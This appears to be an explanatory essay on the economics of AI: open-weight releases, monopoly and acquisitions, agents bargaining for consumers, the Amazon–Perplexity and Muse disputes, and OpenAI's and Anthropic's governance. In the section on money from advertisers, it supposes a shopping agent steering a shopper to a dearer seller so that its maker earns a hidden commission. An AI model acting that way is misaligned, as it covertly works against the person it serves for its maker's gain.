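A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the profit it could make from the model, so open weights suit companies that make their money elsewhere. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls one motive "layer defense", in which a company that is strong in one layer of the industry pays for free alternatives in another so that nobody there can charge a high margin. Its example is the chipmaker Nvidia, which it says is investing $26 billion in research and development on open-weight models. Suppose a customer spends $100 on AI from a closed developer, which keeps $50 as profit and spends the rest on chips. If a free model does the same job, the customer can spend the whole $100 on chips.

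Developers who trail the leaders lose little by publishing their models, because a second-best model earns little rent. They may also gain users and outside improvements. A Letter a Day counts five independent Chinese laboratories, and Mistral in France, that publish weights and pursue different lines of work in parallel. Governments may want open models too. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends that middle powers pool money and talent in a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the race competitive without trying to win it.

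These motives differ in how long they last. Nvidia gains from free models for as long as it sells chips, but a trailing laboratory that catches up has profits to protect, and so a reason to stop releasing its models. Carvalho also thinks competition with China might push developers away from open releases. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, fears that a handful of companies with no open competitor could charge far more, since he would pay ten times today's prices for the AI he uses. One enthusiast's willingness to pay is weak evidence about the market, and Alderson allows that faster hardware may make a good-enough model easier to train. Still, a free model only slightly worse than the leader's limits what the leader can charge, even if hardly anyone uses it.

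### When a better product threatens an old one

A developer often already sells an older model, whose earnings a new one would replace. Suppose an established company earns $6 billion from an AI product that nobody else offers. A better version would raise this to $8 billion but would cost $3 billion to finish. The company would spend $3 billion to gain $2 billion, so it doesn't build the new version. A newcomer that could earn $5 billion from the same idea would make $2 billion after paying the same cost, so it goes ahead. This is Arrow's replacement effect, which he set out in 1962 for a monopolist secure from new competitors.

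Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 with the case of a monopolist who is not secure, because a newcomer could enter the market. If the newcomer's launch would cut the established company's profit from $6 billion to $1 billion, keeping the newcomer out is worth $5 billion to the company, while getting in is worth only $2 billion to the newcomer. The company will therefore outbid the newcomer for the patent, even if it never uses it. It can pay more because one monopolist usually earns more than two competitors combined, which economists call the efficiency effect. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) examines this argument, which implies that even a monopolist who is bad at research may outspend better rivals.

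Money does not reliably buy discoveries, however. In *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) found that when research is uncertain, the established firm patents the innovation less than half the time. A company that earns $6 billion a year during the race has less reason to hurry than a rival that earns nothing. Reinganum concluded that lasting monopoly is much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggests.

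The established company can avoid the race by buying its rival. The newcomer in the example would accept any price above $2 billion, and the company would pay up to $5 billion. After the purchase, finishing the project would still cost $3 billion and add only $2 billion, so the company shelves it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this behaviour in the drug industry, where outsiders can see whether work on a drug continues after its owner changes. They followed more than 16,000 projects begun by more than 4,000 companies over two and a half decades. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class and with the same mechanism.

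Projects bought by overlapping companies were 23.4% less likely to show continued development than projects bought by other companies, although the two groups had looked alike before the sale. The drop appeared mainly where the buyer faced few competing drugs or had a patent far from expiry, the conditions under which the replacement effect should be strongest. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the value at which American companies must notify antitrust authorities.

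Innocent explanations fit the evidence less well. The result held for companies that had only one drug, so buyers dropping the weakest of several projects doesn't fully explain it. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, which makes it less likely that buyers wanted the scientists rather than the drug. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions. They had to infer the motive from what happened to the drugs, and they leave the overall effect on society open because the hope of a lucrative sale may encourage people to start drug companies.

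### What carries over to AI

A drug company that buys and shelves a patented molecule can keep everyone else from selling it for years. An AI developer that shelves a start-up's model has much weaker protection, because other laboratories can reach the same capability by a different route and the start-up's engineers can resign. Buying out one rival also helps little if several remain, and there may now be five, six or seven leading laboratories, according to Big Technology. With that many rivals, a developer that shelved its own better model would probably not protect its old one either.

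Arrow's effect should be stronger in a company whose main income comes from an older business. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had more than enough money and computing power to exploit it, but OpenAI and Anthropic got ahead. Goldstein and Salib cite this case to show that newcomers can enter the industry. If Google hesitated in order to protect its search advertising, the case would also fit Arrow's theory, but large companies are slow for many reasons and it is unclear which ones applied here.

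Arrow's comparison also concerned cheaper ways of making the same product. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that his ranking can reverse when the innovation is a new and better product. A monopolist can then have more reason to innovate than a firm that would face a competitor. A monopolist that sells both the old and new products can set their prices together so that they don't undercut each other. AI developers often sell several models at once and charge more for the best one, which should weaken the replacement effect.

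Releasing a small, cheap model that does nearly everything the expensive one does would most help people with little money, but it would also reduce the developer's most lucrative sales. Whether the developer releases it probably depends on whether someone else is about to release a similar model.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Most of these calculations therefore depend on how many rivals a developer has and how soon they catch up. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several can. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, described parts of the AI supply chain as monopolistic or oligopolistic.

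Formally, a market is a natural monopoly if C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ are any two quantities that add up to the total, Q. AI meets this definition if, as in the earlier example, training costs $1 billion and each user costs $5 a year. One firm could then serve 100 million people for a year for $1.5 billion, while two firms with 50 million each would spend $2.5 billion between them. Goldstein and Salib answer that the second $1 billion hardly matters in such a large market, since they expected OpenAI alone to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. The formal claim still stands, but it matters much less in practice, because a second firm can pay for its own training and still make money.

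They also think followers can train nearly as good a model for far less. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. Doubling performance also takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes 1,000 times more, a model 90% as good as the leader's needs only about 35% of the computing power. A follower who also waits eight months halves that cost, to a little over a sixth of what the leader paid.

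The missing 10% may be worth more than it sounds. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake in 37% of attempts, compared with 13% for an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time. Customers with long tasks might pay a large premium for the better agent, so a leader could keep earning rent from them after prices for simple questions had collapsed.

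The record so far mostly supports Goldstein and Salib. They say open-weight models consistently match what the best closed models could do about six months earlier. Their main example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, about seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just over $5 million, about a twentieth of GPT-4's. Critics quickly pointed out that this figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now repeat the method without paying for the discovery. Big Technology describes later Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, as approaching the American frontier.

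Prices have fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). In August 2025, it charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 to read the same amount. Goldstein and Salib date o3 to January of that year, but OpenAI released it in April, so the eightfold drop took about four months, half as long as they say. List prices overstate the saving if a newer model uses more tokens on the same task. Even so, a monopolist would be unlikely to cut prices this much.

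Another fear is that an early lead would grow because more users would give a developer more data, which would improve its model and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib think this has largely stopped being true. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the right ones. Users' conversations add little to this process, because the scarce input is a good set of practice problems, which engineers build. They admit that user data could matter again if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's by guiding real people through them.

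Carvalho's account of concentration is a deliberate worst case, which he calls a tail risk. To outpace China and revive growth, governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them, and limit competition among them. The companies then use cheap capital to buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and businesses that use AI. Their remaining customers face what economists call hold-up. For example, an accounting firm might replace staff who cost $10 million a year with a model that costs $2 million. Once the staff have gone, the supplier can raise its price to $9 million, and the firm will pay because rebuilding the old workforce would cost even more.

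A single rival that still charges $2 million would make this plan fail. Carvalho acknowledges this and says the leading companies would have to act together, which he thinks may not be difficult if the government has already restricted their number and relaxed antitrust law. He also describes a case in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run. Small organisations could then run their own systems, so threatening to cut them off would no longer work. Carvalho, writing days after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, thought this case had become much more likely.

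Carvalho agrees with Goldstein and Salib that cheap imitation destroys market power, but he doubts that governments will allow it to continue. They may restrict advanced models on security grounds, which would protect the leading developers. He also expects profits to move elsewhere if models stop being profitable. In the internet boom, investors expected Cisco, which supplied the equipment, to make a fortune, but the big winners were platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon. Goldstein and Salib concede that a firm elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains, and they note that the markets for chips look more concentrated than the market for models.

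They offer a scenario of their own to show what competition might do. World output grows at 10% a year, from $110 trillion to $672 trillion by 2045. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy and take in $10 trillion each, but competition holds their margins to 1%, about what American grocers earn, so each makes a profit of $100 billion. Nearly all the benefit goes to other people, and wealth inequality may fall. This result depends mostly on the margin. At 20%, the four companies would together make $8 trillion a year, about 1.2% of world output. In Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), *How to Count AIs*, the same two authors and a colleague are noticeably gloomier. They see "a good chance" that, as things stand, the returns from automation will go to the few companies that own the technology, though they add that this isn't guaranteed.

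Goldstein and Salib describe the four companies as "immensely powerful" even in the optimistic version. Each would have a profit margin no higher than a supermarket's, but would carry out about 1.5% of the world's economic activity on terms it could revise.

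## Who would pay for AI that acts for the weaker side

Companies sell general AI assistants to millions of people, but an agent that takes the side of tenants or patients, by bargaining, complaining, suing or lobbying for them, needs someone to pay for that work. People who would gain a great deal from it as a group may still fail to pay for it, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

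Suppose a proposed law would save 10 million tenants $50 each and cost 20 landlords $25 million each. Both sides have $500 million at stake. A $5 million lobbying campaign would cut the law's chance of passing by 40 percentage points. One landlord could pay for the whole campaign and still gain, because a 40-point better chance of keeping $25 million is worth $10 million. An equally effective campaign for the law would be worth $20 to each tenant and cost each of them only 50 cents if they all paid. But a tenant gets the saving whether or not she pays, and her 50 cents wouldn't change the outcome, so she has reason to let the others pay.

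AI agents help most where people have claims of their own. If a landlord wrongly keeps $50 of a deposit, few tenants will spend three hours writing letters to get it back, but many would let an agent do it for $1. Agents help less with lobbying. If a law would save a tenant $50 and her message has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes, the message is worth a two-hundredth of a cent to her, so even an agent that charges 2 cents is too expensive. Olson thought large groups overcome this problem mainly by compelling people to contribute or by offering members something that outsiders don't get. An agent could use the second method by recovering deposits for $5 a month and putting 50 cents of each payment towards campaigning. With a million subscribers, that would raise $6 million a year.

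Olson's argument predicts who spends money better than it predicts who wins. Tenants have 10 million votes and the landlords have only 20, so a politician may side with the tenants even if they never organise. The argument applies best to technical rules that few voters follow, such as how an AI agent may log in to a website.

### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to interact with the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California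 law.

The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that, in its case against Perplexity, Amazon accused the company of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising, and said it was defending people's right to choose their own AI.

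A federal judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from the store. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that to win under the hacking law, Amazon would have to prove, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute, which works on free speech, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the judges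 also said a ban "would impair consumer choice".

Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the court confined its decision to the facts then before it and set no general rule for AI agents. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

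Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge cut parts of the suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

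### Blocking an agent without a court

A company that loses its hacking claim can still block an agent. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant that Meta had launched earlier that month, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which go into secure storage. Constantin also reports Amazon's broader argument that shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants.

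The security concern is reasonable. A service that holds millions of logins would attract thieves, and a shop cannot easily tell a customer's agent from a criminal's if neither identifies itself. But shops also turn away agents that do identify themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* found that Amazon, in its instructions to automated visitors, tells 99 named agents to stay off the entire site. It also points out that Amazon is enforcing the conditions of an agreement with the shopper, which Meta never signed. A fairer rule might require agents to identify themselves and allow shops to refuse them only for specific reasons, such as a known security flaw.

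Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. Its advertising revenue is approaching $20 billion a quarter, according to Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus*, and adverts have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle. Amazon also has its own assistant. In Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that American customers who shop through the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. The assistant may persuade people to buy more, or big spenders may just like using it. Jassy denied that outside agents had caused Amazon's disappointing advertising results in the third quarter, so any loss is probably still to come.

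Blocking agents works best for a shop that customers won't leave. Walmart and Best Buy have made deals with Meta, which had more than 10 million people set up on Muse within about two months. If shoppers start choosing shops their agents can use, Amazon will lose sales by blocking those agents. A tenant can't go elsewhere when the only landlord with a vacant flat refuses to deal with agents.

### Money from advertisers and sellers

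Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and it discloses that the way a person uses Muse can influence the adverts they see. This doesn't show that Muse recommends products for pay, but Meta has a financial incentive to make it do so. Mint reports that the average purchase through Muse exceeds $200, so a hypothetical 5% commission from sellers would bring in more than $10 per purchase on average. Suppose one shop sells a vacuum cleaner for $200 and pays this commission, while another sells the same model for $190 and pays nothing. An agent loyal to the shopper would pick the cheaper one, but its maker would earn $10 if it steered her to the other, and she would probably never notice that she had paid $10 extra.

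Sellers can also exploit an agent's weaknesses without paying its maker. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market where AI agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents, and placed orders. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order satisfied a customer only if it included everything she had asked for, and her agent's task was to find such an order at the lowest price.

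All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave speed of reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A chain that answers instantly could take business from a better family restaurant that takes a minute longer. The models also made worse choices from longer lists of search results. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this comes partly from the design of their market, and developers have since replaced these models, so the exact figures matter less than the kind of weakness. A business that learns how agents choose can redesign its offers to suit them much faster than customers can find out what went wrong.

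### Licences

In much of the world, only licensed professionals may give certain kinds of legal, medical or financial advice. Most American states forbid anyone but a lawyer to practise law, and the rule can cover software that advises a tenant on her particular case. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have a chatbot coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder said state bar officials threatened him with prosecution, and he then dropped the plan.

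Olson's argument helps to explain why such rules last. Each lawyer who handles evictions has an income to protect, while a typical tenant needs advice once in several years and won't campaign to make it cheaper. But the rules also protect people who cannot judge the advice they get, and a tenant who gets bad advice can lose her home. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, alleged in 2024 that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A full ban still seems hard to justify where the realistic alternative is no advice, as it is for many people with small claims. Regulators could instead let tested agents handle narrow tasks, such as deposits and benefit forms, and make their suppliers pay for mistakes.

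### When one side has the better agent

Even an agent that is loyal, legal and free to enter may face a stronger one. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller. Both sides had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree.

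Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weak agent by comparing 39 cases in which every pairing of models had reached a deal, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. When both sides used the strong model, buyers got about 6% off the retail price. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more than those buyers, which is up to $600 on a $30,000 car. Sellers with a weaker model took in 7% to 14% less. These percentages refer to revenue, so the loss of profit could be far greater. A trader who buys a bicycle for $80 and would have sold it for $100 loses 70% of her profit if her agent accepts $86.

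The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model altered the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the seller was GPT-3.5, the weakest seller, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If that holds in real markets, a shopper would gain little from an expensive agent, but a small supplier selling to a supermarket chain could lose a lot by using a cheap one.

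Weak agents also made mistakes that a sensible person would avoid. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, agreed to deals above its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. These breaches were most common when budgets were low, so people with little money would suffer most from them. But wealthier users can lose out too, because agents with generous budgets bargained less hard, and some revealed their budget and then paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues did little to tune the agents' instructions and used models that are now old, and no real money changed hands.

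Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee told Anthropic's model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, and nobody knew who had which. Only one of the all-Opus versions counted, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

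In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, on an average price of about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Buyers with Haiku overpaid relative to buyers with Opus by roughly 12% of the average price, a much larger disadvantage than in the study by Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price to limit what a seller can ask.

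The people with weaker agents apparently didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but chance could easily produce that split. The sums were small and everyone was trading with colleagues, so people might look harder at a deal for a car. But if customers can't tell a good agent from a bad one, competition will do little to improve agents, and independent testing becomes much more valuable.

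### Whether a basic agent for everyone narrows the gap

Both bargaining experiments compare weak agents with strong ones, but neither compares an agent with a person bargaining alone, as most people do now. To show why this matters, the invented figures below give the average amount a patient recovers from an insurer on a disputed $1,000 bill.

| Situation | Patient with little money | Wealthy patient | Gap between them | Insurer pays the two |
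|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents; wealthy patients hire lawyers | $100 | $500 | $400 | $600 |
| Everyone also gets a free basic agent | $300 | $500 | $200 | $800 |
| Wealthy patients buy a better agent | $300 | $600 | $300 | $900 |
| The insurer buys a strong agent too | $80 | $500 | $420 | $580 |

The free agent helps because most patients with little money used to give up, and an agent keeps filling in the forms. Wealthy patients then pull ahead again, but the gap stays smaller than it was at first. In the last row, the insurer's agent contests every claim that the insurer once paid to save staff time. The poorer patient and the insurer's typical opponent are both slightly worse off than before anyone had an agent.

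The insurer can spread the cost of a good agent over a million disputes, so it will probably get one. A company or charity that acts for millions of patients can do the same, and a cheap model can still be good. In the simulated restaurant market, GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good home computer, did better for customers than GPT-4o. A basic agent for everyone is therefore most likely to narrow gaps where the main obstacle is effort, as with refunds and benefit claims, and least likely where skill decides the result.

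Agents might also make more prices negotiable. Most shops charge everyone the same price because haggling with each customer would take too long, and this protects people who haggle badly. If agents can haggle in almost no time, shops may drop fixed prices, and people with weak agents would pay more than they do today. Consumer law could prevent that by requiring shops to keep offering a posted price.

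### Subscriptions, dues and taxes

Users can fund some of these agents. Muse is free with paid tiers, and 46% of the participants in Project Deal said they would pay for an agent like theirs. Those participants were not typical customers, since they worked for an AI company and had just received $100 to spend, but even a much lower share would support a business. People who cannot afford a subscription could pay from what they win. A company whose agent takes 20% of every recovered $50 deposit would earn $10 a claim. That fee would give the company a reason to win claims, but not to lobby for a better deposit law, which might reduce its business.

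Rivals of the stronger side may also pay. Meta wants shoppers to reach retailers through its assistant, so it has put far more money into a shopping agent than any consumer group could. Shoppers benefit while Meta is trying to win them over, but its interests may diverge from theirs once they depend on the agent.

Unions and consumer bodies depend less on sellers. A union with 200,000 members could set aside $1 a month from each member's dues, or $2.4 million a year, for an agent that checks payslips and prepares for wage talks. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, has launched an app called Permission Slip, which asks companies to delete people's personal data or stop selling it. California's privacy law gives the app an advantage over shopping agents by letting people appoint someone else to make such requests for them. A similar right for complaints and cancellations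 would make it much harder for companies to turn agents away.

Taxes avoid the free-rider problem, since everyone has to contribute. Tax funding also gives the government a say in what the agent may do, which is a problem if its users have a complaint against the government or against companies with political connections. The United States has funded civil legal aid for people with low incomes since the 1970s. In 1996 Congress barred the organisations that receive this money from bringing class actions, in which many people sue together, and from most lobbying. Legal aid lawyers could still defend a tenant against eviction, but they could no longer sue on behalf of all of a landlord's tenants.

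## What investors are promised and how it limits what a developer can give away

Investors attach conditions to the money they put into AI companies, as Congress did with its money for legal aid. A developer that needs more cash than its customers provide has to offer investors something in return, usually a share of future profit and sometimes votes. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on its share-offering documents. It listed on the Nasdaq in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

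A company's shareholders are paid after its suppliers, lenders and staff. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, which is slightly less than the amount due on these commitments alone. Anthropic has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can pay, but every price cut that spreads its models more widely uses money it will need for suppliers.

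Selling new shares also dilutes existing holders, meaning that each owns a smaller fraction of the company. Suppose a company worth $40 billion sells new shares for $10 billion. It is now worth $50 billion, and the buyers own 20%. An early investor who had 10% now has 8%, but her stake is still worth $4 billion. If the company gave the same number of new shares to charity, she would have 8% of a company still worth $40 billion, a loss of $800 million. Investors can therefore oppose giving shares away even if they welcome selling new shares to pay for chips.

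Investors have much less reason to object to a promise to give away profits while those profits are unlikely. Suppose a young company promises to give away half of a possible $100 billion in profit. If the chance of earning it is one in a thousand, the promise costs the owners $50 million on average, and an investor with a 10% stake bears $5 million of that. Once the chance reaches one in two, the promise costs the owners $25 billion on average, and the same investor bears $2.5 billion. Most of the benefits come early, because the promise attracts idealistic researchers and public goodwill when the company has little else to offer. Later the company already has the researchers, and its investors see mainly the cost. Unless an outsider can enforce the promise, they will press to renegotiate it.

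### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would unduly concentrate power. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also says that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI had no shareholders at the time, so nobody had to give up a stake for these promises.

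In its charter, OpenAI also predicted that it would need substantial resources. In 2019 it set up a commercial company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment turned out to be worth $10 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $9 billion. Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so investors gave up little unless OpenAI succeeded on the scale it was aiming for.

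OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned five days later, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's staff, who held valuable equity. None of them had a vote on the board. But Microsoft supplied the money and computing power, and the staff could leave, so the board could not run the company against their wishes.

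Investors then made their money conditional on a new structure. When the Japanese group SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, the terms allowed it to hold back at least $10 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation that October and abolished the profit caps.

| Holder | Before October 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit | Full control, and all profit above the investors' caps | 26% of the shares, the right to appoint the board, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
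| Microsoft | Profit up to a cap, equivalent to 32.5% of the shares before the latest funding rounds | Roughly 27%, with no cap |
| Staff, former staff and other investors | Profit up to a cap | 47%, with no cap |

OpenAI said in December 2024 that investors putting in such large sums wanted conventional shares. Altman said in May 2025 that capping investors' returns made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong developers. The new structure also gave the nonprofit a large and valuable stake immediately, whereas its old claim would have paid nothing until investors had reached their caps.

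Critics answered that the old claim would be most valuable in the outcome OpenAI was working towards. *Not For Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop an earlier plan that would also have ended the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan but still removed the caps.

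To compare the nonprofit's old and new terms, suppose that investors' caps totaled $1 trillion and the company paid out its profits once. If profits were $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If profits were $5 trillion, it would get $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever its right to more shares brought in. The old terms are better for the nonprofit once profits pass about $1.35 trillion. The exchange was probably good for the nonprofit if the company expected only to be very successful, but it looks much worse if the company expects to automate most paid work.

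The two attorneys general secured one strong protection, which requires the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The rule doesn't cover prices or the division of profits, so directors may still weigh what shareholders want when deciding those.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's commercial company has been one since the reorganisation. Delaware law requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

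The legal form matters most when the public interest would cost shareholders money. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter, such as Anthropic's, is meant to let directors refuse. But outsiders have very little power to make them refuse, because only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's.

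Two special shares that pay no income largely determine who controls Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders jointly hold one that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four founders who agree can outvote all the public shareholders combined. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the other share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Kingston, a business ethicist, notes in a forum comment that Anthropic announced the first trust-appointed majority on 14 April 2026.

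The trust may not fully control that majority. The Tech Portal counts four of the seven directors as the trust's. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report and so a weaker source, the trust only nominates the fourth director. Appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier". If Head Topics is right, the trust can fill three seats alone and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust could stop the founders from choosing the remaining director, but it couldn't install a majority they opposed.

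NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, except by electing directors who would do so. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. Employees get votes on such special matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

Public shareholders can change very little for now. They have one vote per share, but the founders' votes decide the elections that the trust doesn't. Once most founders have left, their special share will lapse and directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Shareholders would then need several annual meetings to replace the directors they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

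This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to share less and from anyone who wants it to share more, because seven founders and five trustees have the final say. Users have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What the share-offering documents tell investors

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must first disclose their finances and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Anthropic refers to its public purpose 42 times in the filing but tells investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve that purpose, according to the L.A. Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The column criticises Anthropic for giving shareholders no voice while asking them to trust the founders.

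NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its purpose, even if this reduces shareholder value in the near term. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a similar passage, in which Anthropic says its structure could lead to decisions that conflict even with its long-term financial interests. Such warnings make lawsuits harder to win, so they give the company more freedom to be generous, but they don't oblige it to be.

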